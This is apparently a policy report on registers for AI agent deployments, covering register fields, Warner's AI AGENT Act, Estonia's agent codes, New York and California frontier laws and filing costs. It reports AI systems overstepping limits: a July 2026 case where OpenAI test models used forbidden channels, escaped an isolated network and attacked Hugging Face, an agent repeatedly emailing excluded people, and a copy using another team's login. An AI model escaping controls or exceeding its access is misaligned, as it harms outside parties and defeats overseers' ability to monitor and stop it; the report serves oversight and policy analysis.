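| May do | Place and cancel orders; pay for them | Everyone |
| Limits | €5,000 an order, €20,000 a day | Regulator |
| May not do | Add suppliers, change bank details, sign contracts | Everyone |
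| Can reach | The purchasing system and one payment account; the login also allows changes to supplier records | Regulator |
| What enforces the limits | The bank blocks payments above either limit; only written instructions forbid changes to supplier records | Regulator |
| Model and tools | Model family and platform; exact version and date of last change; email and web search | Family: everyone. Rest: regulator |
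| Approval | None within the limits; the purchasing manager approves larger orders, about 12 a day | Everyone, without the amounts |
| Stopping | The duty desk suspends the login within ten minutes; the bank can freeze the account; orders that suppliers have accepted stand | Telephone number: everyone. Rest: regulator |
| Logs | The provider keeps them for 12 months, and the firm has a daily copy; the bank and suppliers have their own records | Regulator |

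The daily limit matters more than the limit on each order. The agent could get round the €5,000 ceiling without any bad intent, by splitting a €12,000 purchase into three orders of €4,000. If it went wrong on a Friday night and nobody looked until Monday morning, it could spend the Saturday and Sunday allowances, €40,000 in all. Without a daily limit, an agent that placed ten orders an hour at the maximum would spend €2.4 million over the same 48 hours. A regulator comparing thousands of entries could estimate this worst case for each one as

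largest possible loss = spending limit per day × days before somebody would notice.

The estimate covers only money the agent spends through the account, so it leaves out other harm, such as the effect on a supplier with eight staff that hires temporary workers to fill a mistaken order.

This entry also records that only the agent's written instructions stop it from changing suppliers' bank details. Instructions may not be enough, since Voroshilov's agent kept trying to email people its rules excluded until a separate check blocked each attempt. An IT administrator could probably remove the excess access in an afternoon once the firm had been required to record it. The firm would be reluctant to publish such a weakness, and attackers could exploit it, so it belongs in the confidential part.

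The manufacturer could fill in most of the fields alone. It would have to ask the provider for the exact model version, the tools and an account of how the provider handles logs. The provider could supply the same text to all its customers, as suppliers do with templates for the Dutch register. Each customer would still have to write the purpose, limits, reach and approval fields itself.

### Identifiers and cards

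The supplier who receives the strange order can use this entry only if something in the order leads to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, so that anyone who deals with that instance can look up information about it. Among other things, this would help people find out whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most worthwhile where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

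An instance is a much smaller unit than a deployment. If the purchasing agent starts a new session for each of 60 orders a day, it will have about 22,000 instances in a year. Registering each one separately would be useless, but all 22,000 identifiers could point to one entry, with the details of each order kept in the logs. The register would then hold information that changes over months or years, and the identifiers would be used to look up information that changes by the hour.

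Kolt (2025), a legal scholar who worked with Chan on the identifiers paper, reaches similar questions from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* examines three familiar problems: an agent knows things that the person it acts for does not, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. Discretion corresponds to the fields on permissions and approval. Loyalty is easy to leave off a form. A company that builds a shopping agent might earn a commission from the shops, and the agent's permissions would not show it, so the second question in the list includes anyone else who pays for the agent's choices. Kolt also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret, which is a reason to record who can stop an agent as well as who watches it.

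Technical directories of agents already exist, but they were designed for another purpose. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents from different companies exchange messages, uses an "agent card", a small file that an agent's operator publishes at a web address. It gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, the address for requests and how to log in. A supplier could publish a card for its sales agent, and the manufacturer's agent would read it to learn how to request a quotation. The manufacturer's agent only sends requests, so it would not need a card, and the directory could therefore omit the agent that has the power to spend.

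Even for the agents they describe, such cards list skills but not limits. A card might list "can issue refunds", but a customer's lawyer would also want to know the largest refund the agent may issue alone, who authorised it and where the records are. An operator has good reason to keep the details that other software needs to connect accurate, because errors lose business, but it has no such reason to add a telephone number for complaints. A register could still use the format by adding a link from the card to the official entry.

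Developers also publish much about their products. The gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in the AI Agent Index were mostly in safety, evaluation and social impact. Only 92 (8%) of the 1,110 fields on other subjects were blank. A register could fill many of the provider's fields from public documents with little effort, and would need legal force mainly to get test results. But the index covers products, so it does not describe the limits or reach of an individual customer's agent.

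### Registering the companies behind agents

An American bill, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would leave most of this detail out of the register and put some of it elsewhere. Warner circulated a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July as S. 5051. The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice (a "custodial user agent" in the June draft) manage their purchases, posts and settings on large online platforms. The draft defines these as platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year.

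Each company that offers such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before any of its agents used a large platform. A company whose agents serve two million people would register once, and so would a hobbyist with a home-made shopping bot, because the draft counts a person who runs an agent purely for their own use as a provider. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Warner's office, refers to agents "registered with the FTC", but the draft requires providers to register, not agents.

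The draft does not list what a provider must file. The FTC could set standard terms and let providers attest that they meet them. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the provider must wait for the result before operating. If not, a fraudulent provider could operate for almost six months before anyone checked its claims.

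| Question | Where the June draft puts the answer | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The provider's registration | Not specified |
| On whose behalf? | A digital credential from the user | The platform |
| What may it do? | The credential's scope; FTC limits for particular settings | The platform and the user |
| What can it reach? | At most what the user can reach on the platform | The platform |
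| Which model and tools? | Nowhere | Nobody |
| How far without approval? | The user's own directions | The user and the provider |
| How can it be stopped? | The user withdraws consent, the platform refuses access, or the FTC strikes off the provider | All three |
| Where are its logs? | The provider keeps real-time records | The user, on request |

The credential would be the most informative part of the scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days from the law's passage to identify or write standards for it. These would cover limited and revocable permissions, checks on an agent's identity and registration status, immediate notice when a permission is withdrawn, and auditable records. A bank that received a request from an agent could then see what the customer currently allowed, which it could not reliably learn from a register entry.

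Warner's office says registration would protect users from malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook already knew who had made that app, so a list of names alone would not have prevented the scandal. The draft's duties on providers would have been more relevant. Under them, an agent could use customers' data only as needed for the service, could not profit at the user's expense, and could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these rules, and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

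The duty to keep records has a gap. Users can see the records of what an agent did for them, but they can also have them deleted. That makes sense for privacy, but less sense if the user is the wrongdoer or the harm fell on somebody else, such as a seller who received hundreds of false orders. The draft does not provide for the FTC to inspect records routinely, so the agency would have to use its general investigative powers. The FTC would also have to work with other agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

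Unlike most deployment registers, the scheme gives outsiders the power to refuse. A platform may turn away any agent whose provider has not registered, much as medical journals could turn away unregistered trials. But journals did not compete with the researchers who sent them papers, whereas a platform may have its own shopping agent and a reason to keep out rivals. To prevent this, Warner's scheme would require platforms to give other companies' agents access on fair terms and the same quality of connection as their own. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, which would publish them with personal and business secrets removed. The provider could appeal and would have a provisional 14 days to fix the fault. Outsiders might learn more about how agents misbehave from the published refusals than from the registrations.

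The bill would not cover most agents that companies use. The manufacturer's agent orders from 140 ordinary suppliers, so its provider would have to register only if the agent also shopped on one of the giant consumer platforms. The city's system for ranking benefit applications would not be covered. The bill would create a developer register for one kind of agent, linked to a system of live permissions. If it became law, it would take effect after a year, or sooner if the FTC finished its rules. Congress has little time left to pass the bill, which would lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A senator would then have to introduce it again.

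### Estonia's code for each person

Estonia has come closer to a law, with a proposed register whose entries would identify the people agents act for. It would build on the eleven-digit personal code that every resident has. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), by the government's former chief information officer, explains that this code identifies a person but does not give access to anything. It appears on invoices and class lists, and a thief who knows it gains nothing without the owner's ID card or phone and the PIN.

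Estonians already use these codes to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, using permissions the company has granted. There are more than 190 such permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. The tax board can therefore see that the accountant is not the owner, what the accountant may do, and when that authority ends. If the owner gives an AI agent the same job, the agent logs in as the owner and the tax board can't tell them apart. Ilves wants agents to be included in this arrangement.

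In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced Estonia's plan to create digital identities for AI agents. According to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, owners should be able to specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit. Foreign newspapers reported that Estonia was about to give robots legal rights, but Ilves replied that nobody was proposing rights or legal personhood for agents.

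In the design that Ilves described in August, each person would receive a second code in the same format, probably beginning with a 9, in a separate register. The code would not belong to any particular agent. Ilves cites the technologist Taavi Kotka, who points out that one person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. An entry for each would be out of date by the evening. With one lasting code that has specific permissions attached, the owner could change the software without updating the register.

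Estonia's early plans would have let both companies and individuals register agents, with several for each person. The government's draft law was narrower. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, at first only individuals will be able to register agents, and only one each. The government will see how this works before going further. Under these rules, the manufacturer could not register its purchasing agent.

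Limiting each person to one registration also loses some information. If a person registers one agent and runs five, four are missing from the register. If all five use the same code, as in Ilves's design, a tax official looking at a bad declaration can find the owner but not the agent responsible, and cancelling the code stops all five. Cancelling one permission would be more precise, but only if the system includes permissions from the start.

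In *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности*, an article in a Russian-language Estonian business newspaper, Прууль (2026) reported that the government had allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law and that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister.

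Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and thought it could be dangerous in its current form. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need ways to prove its identity and sign that are as strong as an Estonian ID card's. If agents had weaker ones and their owners gave them broad powers, attackers would target the agents, and the whole system would be less secure than before.

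Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines that act in their name. This answers the worry about personhood better than it answers Ansper. According to Ilves, a personal code is safe to print on an invoice only because a separate card and PIN protect the owner. Without similar protection, anybody could copy an agent's code, so a bank that received it would know only whom the agent claimed to represent. ComplexDiscovery, a news site about legal technology, reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what such an entry could prove.

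The government's stated aim is broader than the minister's reply. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code should also ensure that agents' actions are safe, controlled and linked to a particular person. A register can provide that link, but a code would not ensure safety or control, which depend on what the agent can access and who enforces its limits. In Vahtras's own example, people give agents their credit card details to book flights, but an airline that receives a valid card number has no reason to ask for an agent code. The code would distinguish people from machines only where services required it and agents could no longer log in as their owners.

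ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* describes an Estonian working group's argument that limits belong in the systems that receive an agent's actions. For the purchasing agent, the bank should refuse a payment of €5,001, rather than leaving the limit to the agent's instructions. The entry would then describe a limit that holds even if the agent misbehaves, and an inspector could check it more easily by asking the bank.

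RIA's €1 million project, which runs from May 2026 to April 2028, will develop ways for a public service to check whom an agent represents and what it may do, and will test them in one complete service. Its principles include permissions that the owner can withdraw and records of what each agent did and under whose authority. The separate AI identity initiative deals with how people grant that authority. If the law passes quickly, Estonians could have agent codes well before public services have a tested way to check what an agent is allowed to do.

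The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, less than three weeks after ERR reported the objections, leaving the decision to parliament. As Teige (2026) explains in *Estonia's Code for AI*, the bill would amend the Public Information Act so that people could register a code linking them to software that acts for them. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

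## What would a register of frontier systems need to record?

The manufacturer's purchasing agent deals with a bank and 140 suppliers, so somebody outside the firm would probably notice if it went wrong. A frontier system, built on one of the most capable models of its time, may work for months without dealing with anyone outside the company that developed it. Developers often use stronger models internally than any they sell. A register that listed only models on sale would omit these internal deployments, which include some of the riskiest uses of AI.

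### Inside the developer

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from use by customers. Customers get a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, through an interface that limits and logs what they do. Staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may be able to rewrite its instructions. They may also let it change the company's code, start training runs and give tasks to other AI systems. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

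Internal use can also affect many outsiders. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's plan for the Grok model to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. Users would see the recommendations without having access to the model that made them. Another internal use is building the next model. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code. An unnoticed flaw in such work could reach customers in a later model, long after the deployment that caused it had ended.

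Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, for three gaps. A rule may leave unclear whether it covers internal use, require checks at fixed moments even though the system keeps changing, or leave regulators unable to find out which systems exist.

| Rules | Does internal use count? | When must the developer look again? | What reaches the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
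| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably, once the developer builds the model into a system for its own use | When the developer judges that capabilities have changed materially | The developer's safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Every three months for risk summaries, every year for the framework | Confidential summaries and incident reports |
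| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a list of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a federal bill from 2025) | The developer has duties, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release outside the company | The bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask |

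The EU's rules have the widest reach on paper. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempts only those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules cover most internal use. But they also write that the detailed model reports, which contain the test results, are due only when a model goes on the market, so for internal systems regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's procedures. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if internal use puts a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then as well. A company that wants to file less will argue that internal use does not put a model on the market.

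The state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The requirement might apply after 50 engineers have tried a model for a week, or only once the whole company depends on it. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. A system that it assessed in January could gain new tools and extra training throughout February without any single change reaching that threshold.

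The federal bill would let officials demand the most information, but they would have to know which companies to ask, and a company that never releases its model gives no sign of having one. Kwon and Casper's evidence consists of legal texts, so it shows what companies could leave out but not how much they do.

### What New York and California keep on file

Both state laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York amended its law this year to bring it closer to California's, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*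 (2026). The table uses the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| What the developer must do | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Register | No duty | File names, addresses, owners and three contacts; renew every two years |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, and review it yearly | Yes, and review it yearly |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes, with intended uses and a risk summary | Yes, with intended uses and a risk summary |
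| Summarise risks from internal use, in confidence | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state agrees |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No such clause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

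In its safety framework, a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which both laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer sets its own thresholds and must then keep to them. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleges OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder thought such a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

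New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to file, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services runs the portal through a new office and will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) accurately describes the contents as "corporate information". A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but it does not have to name its models. A company with one model in testing would therefore file much the same entry as a company with 40,000 agents working on its own code. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

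The quarterly summary of internal risk is the closest either state comes to a register entry about deployments. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use, but the summary need not identify any system. A company could truthfully report that it had assessed its internal use and found the chance of catastrophe low, and the state would still not know what the systems were doing, what they could access, how many copies were running or who could stop them. Officials also don't receive the data behind the summary. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes that weakened the state's bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a narrower definition of some incidents, which now have to cause actual harm.

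New York could go further without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office decide the form of the registration statement, require further information in it, and add reporting duties by regulation, so the office could add questions about internal deployments to its existing form. *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 3 December the department asked banks, financial technology firms and AI developers how they deploy and supervise agents that carry out tasks for customers. Officials will learn little from that request about what developers do internally. *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state also launched a centre in November to test frontier models independently. Officials could compare its results with developers' own summaries.

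### Sharing reports among states

Most states have no such law, and their officials would see none of these filings. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

New York's law seems to allow this. The office may, at its discretion, send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention internal summaries, so New York is the better place to start. New York's law also exempts shared reports from disclosure, but only under New York's own public records law. A state that received a copy would need its own exemption, or a journalist there might be able to request it.

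Sharing the information New York collects would leave other states with the same gaps. They would learn that a company judged its internal risk to be low, but not what the company was running.

### Fields from the loss-of-control playbook

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a playbook for officials who worry about loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. Officials should therefore concentrate on three factors outside the model:

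- **Deployment context** is the intended use together with the environment in which the system runs.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities in that environment through which the system can affect the world.
- **Permissions** are the authorisations that the system has to use those affordances.

An entry for the purchasing agent would already list what it is permitted to do separately from what its login lets it do. Affordances also include shared services, other AI systems and the staff. Staff count because, as Stix and colleagues warn, future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

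Each factor comes with steps that are easy to turn into register fields. Under context, officials would ask whether the use is high-stakes (which includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research) and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Under affordances, they would ask whether the task needs each affordance and what each action it allows could lead to. Permissions should be the minimum the task needs, and any reduction in human oversight should bring a benefit that justifies the risk.

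The playbook's three factors leave out how much of the system is running, how quickly someone would notice a problem, and who could stop it. The hypothetical entry below adds these for a developer that uses an unreleased model to improve its own training code.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Writes and tests training code on the company's research network |
| Stakes | High: AI research and development |
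| Connections | Its code goes into the next model; it can give tasks to two other AI systems |
| Affordances | Code store, training queue, staff chat, one shared service for downloading software |
| Permissions | May change experimental code and start small training runs; an engineer approves the rest |
| Safeguards removed | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| Scale | Up to 4,000 copies at once |
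| Monitoring | Another AI model checks every action; staff see an alert after 45 minutes on average |
| Stopping | A named duty engineer can suspend every copy within 15 minutes, day or night |
| Past incidents | One this year: a copy used a login that belonged to another team |

The added fields are most useful in combination:

actions before a stop = copies × actions per copy per hour × hours to notice and stop.

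If each copy takes 30 actions an hour, the 4,000 copies take 120,000 actions in the hour between a problem starting and all of them stopping. If an alert waits from Friday evening until Monday morning, about 60 hours, they take 7.2 million. Most of those actions would be harmless, but a regulator could use the number to decide which entries to examine first.

Stix and colleagues support their three factors with arguments rather than trial results, and they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. Nobody has tested whether developers that fill in such a form lose control less often.

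### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is a real test case for the list. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company was testing the hacking ability of several of its models internally. The main one was an unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure this ability accurately and ran the models on a network meant to be cut off from the internet. The models communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, got out through a shared internal service, and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently in search of information about the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

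According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself, announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

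Under most schemes, the test would not have been a deployment.

| Scheme | Would the test count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 design for a model register | No | Filing depends on public release |
| EU database of high-risk systems | No | Hacking tests are not a listed high-risk use |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Unclear | The Act exempts testing before release, but the code of practice covers a model's whole life, with reports of serious incidents |
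| SB 53 | Not as a deployment, but perhaps as internal use | To "deploy" is to give a third party access |
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Same as SB 53 | The company itself would have had to register, because it develops frontier models |
| Federal bill | No | Deployment means release outside the developer's custody |

The vocabulary confused officials too. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it was joining a coalition of 15 states and wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible had only been used internally.

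A test has a purpose, an organisation and a setting, so it could fit the definition of a deployment even though the developer expects it to affect nobody. Developers run tests constantly, so listing every one would swamp a register. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers for registration based on what a system does, such as work that the company relies on, access to sensitive infrastructure, or reduced safeguards. The trigger for reduced safeguards would have covered the hacking test but not a routine chemistry quiz. They also consider a simple threshold for the computing power a model uses while it runs, which is easier to check but may have little to do with risk.

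KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53's incident rules did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in either, because it killed or injured nobody, fell short of catastrophic harm, and happened during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes. The last reason is weaker than the others. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts as an incident, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not to see whether the models would evade OpenAI's own controls. The state would still have had to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report even if the exclusion did not apply. A spokesperson said that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities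 anyway.

An accurate entry would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believed the network was isolated and nobody knew about the shared service's weakness, so the affordances field would have listed the service but not the weakness. The safeguards field would have been correct, and an inspector who read it alongside the scale of the test might have asked how well the company had secured the service. A field for stopping the system would not have helped until somebody realised the system needed to be stopped.

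Monitoring is the most important field here. Eleven days passed between the start of the main activity and OpenAI's alert. If a developer had to record how quickly it would notice an escape during a test, it would first have to measure that time, perhaps by staging an escape. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger monitoring during internal testing.

A confidential list of current hacking tests would also have helped afterwards. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, a regulator with the list could have called the few companies running such tests. OpenAI might then have found its agents' involvement up to four days earlier, though the attack was already over. An identifier attached to each agent would have helped much less, because nothing forces agents to carry one after they escape their controls.

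According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such escapes. Other developers may have had escapes without disclosing them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. A regulator would learn that such a log exists from the register's field for past incidents.

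### Secrecy, security and open weights

Developers will object that the entries would reveal trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to disclose their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. That law requires publication, whereas a frontier entry could go to a regulator in confidence. It would also leave out training data and architecture, which rivals would most like to copy. Some of what remains is still sensitive. A competitor would learn a lot from knowing that 4,000 copies of an unreleased model were writing a company's training code. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear power and medicine have all found ways for regulators to check confidential information without publishing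 it. This is a good answer where the regulator has secure systems and staff who understand what they read, and both take time and money to put in place.

The security objection is harder to answer, because a file showing which companies run their strongest models with reduced safeguards, and how quickly anyone would notice an intruder, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Both states limit who may read internal-risk summaries, but every extra copy adds risk. If each state office had a 1% chance a year of leaking its copy, and the leaks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 14% with 15 offices and almost 40% with 50. This is a strong reason to share a short notice that a report exists and let officials ask New York for the rest. It is also a reason to record broad categories, such as "can start training runs", and leave the network details in the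 developer's own files, where an inspector could read them on site.

Even if the rest of the register is confidential, a regulator could publish each developer's name, the number of its high-stakes internal deployments and the date of its last update without helping spies or rivals much. The public could then see whether a company that files every quarter has declared any internal deployments.

A register cannot list every deployment of an open-weight model, because neither the developer nor a regulator can know who is running a published model in private. New York's governor acknowledged this limit when she signed the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), her memorandum would let developers state the limits of their knowledge when they report an incident involving a version modified by an unrelated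 party. The amended act does not repeat that wording, but it lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible.

The objection is weaker against a deployment register than against a model register, because a deployment register does not depend on the developer knowing who the users are. A hospital or a bank that runs an open model could file its own entry and name the model. The register would also cover the developer's internal use before publication, which may be the only period when anyone can describe every deployment of the model. People who download the weights to do harm will not file, and companies that adapt an open model on a small budget fall outside both state laws. For those users, the register can show only the model's name and the date its weights became public.

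## Who should file, when, and how would a missing entry be found?

A hospital that runs an open-weight model privately can register the deployment, but only if somebody there knows about the duty and chooses to comply. Filing therefore has to be easy enough that organisations will do it, and a regulator needs some way to find those that don't.

In most cases the deployer should file, because it chose the purpose and the permissions, and the provider can supply the text about the model. But consumers are unlikely to register a shopping agent they use at home, so its provider would have to file once for all its users.

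### One entry per copy, per purpose or per organisation

Companies can now create AI agents faster than they can keep track of them. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in corporate AI governance. Some described companies whose employees had built thousands of agents, with little or no programming, that nobody monitors. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for this problem, but the specialists mainly wanted something simple: a list of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are still running.

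Agents are also hard to count. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people can copy, split and merge them, and that one may exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

Suppose a logistics firm starts 3,000 agents every working day, or 750,000 over 250 working days. Most run for a few minutes, and together they do 12 jobs, such as answering customs queries and rebooking late deliveries. These figures are invented, as is the one minute per copy in the table. The 2.5 hours and the €40 an hour come from a European Commission estimate.

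| Unit of filing | Entries in the first year | Time per entry | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 750,000 | 1 minute | 12,500 | €500,000 |
| Purpose | 12 | 2.5 hours | 30 | €1,200 |
| Organisation | 1 | 2.5 hours | 2.5 | €100 |

Software could file an entry for every copy and save most of the 12,500 hours that filing by hand would take, but the register would then hold 750,000 entries from one firm, nearly all for agents that had stopped within minutes. A single entry for the whole firm would take the least work, but a reader would learn only that the firm uses AI. Filing one entry per purpose would take one employee about a week, and each copy can carry an identifier that leads back to its entry.

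The registry needs a rule for what counts as one purpose, or the firm could file a single entry for "operations". Agents could share an entry only if they do the same job, affect the same groups of people and have the same permissions. An agent that can issue refunds would then need a separate entry from one that only answers questions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal for a registry that would record each agent separately under its holder's name, describes a related problem in accounting. Companies record software as an asset only above a minimum cost, so a firm with many cheap agents might record none of them unless it groups them. A register with a threshold could miss agents in the same way. If it covered only agents able to spend €1,000 a day, and each of the logistics firm's 3,000 copies could spend €50, none would qualify, although together they could spend €150,000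 a day. The register should add up the limits of all the copies under one entry.

### What an entry costs

Few estimates of the cost of registration have been published. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) supported the failed proposal to drop registration for systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Commission staff estimated that a provider would need at most 2.5 hours to understand the requirements, register itself and enter its systems, or €100 per company at €40 an hour.

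They then estimated how many companies would have to file, starting from the 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI. They assumed that a third of these also develop AI, that a tenth of those developers have high-risk systems, and that a fifth of the companies with high-risk systems could claim the exemption. This leaves 7,425 companies that might register, of which the proposal would have spared 1,485, saving €148,500 a year in total. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* argued that saving each company €100 could not justify losing the safeguard, and the sum is indeed tiny.

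The estimate is weak evidence because the database had not opened and nobody had timed a filing. The staff also treated registration as a yearly cost, though companies mostly do it once. They assumed the information is "readily available" to the provider, but that is less likely for a deployer that has never written down what its system may do.

The same assumptions give a rough cost for a wider filing duty. If a tenth of all 222,750 companies use a high-risk system, 22,275 would file one entry each, at a total cost of €2.2 million. Even if an entry took ten times as long as the staff assumed, the total would be €22 million. That is a tenth of what the staff thought companies would save each year if the EU stopped requiring them to train employees in AI.

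Working out whether they have to file may take firms more time than filling in the form. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms about difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and 12% named a lack of resources. A short online test that told a firm whether it had to file would probably save more time than deleting fields from the form.

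### When an entry should be reopened

An entry can be accurate when an official files it and badly wrong within months. In January, the city in the running example registers its system for ranking benefit applications. The invented entry gives the model's version and records that the only data are application forms, caseworkers open every file, and the applicants are employees and jobseekers.

| Month | What changes | What the entry still shows | When the city should update it |
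|---|---|---|---|
| March | The supplier replaces the model | The old version | Within 30 days, through one notice from the supplier for all its customers |
| May | IT staff connect the system to housing records | Application forms only | Before the connection goes live |
| July | Short of staff, caseworkers stop opening the lowest-ranked fifth of files | Caseworkers open every file | Before the change |
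| September | The city starts ranking self-employed applicants | Employees and jobseekers | Before the change |
| December | The city switches the system off | "In use" | Within 30 days, keeping the old entry visible |

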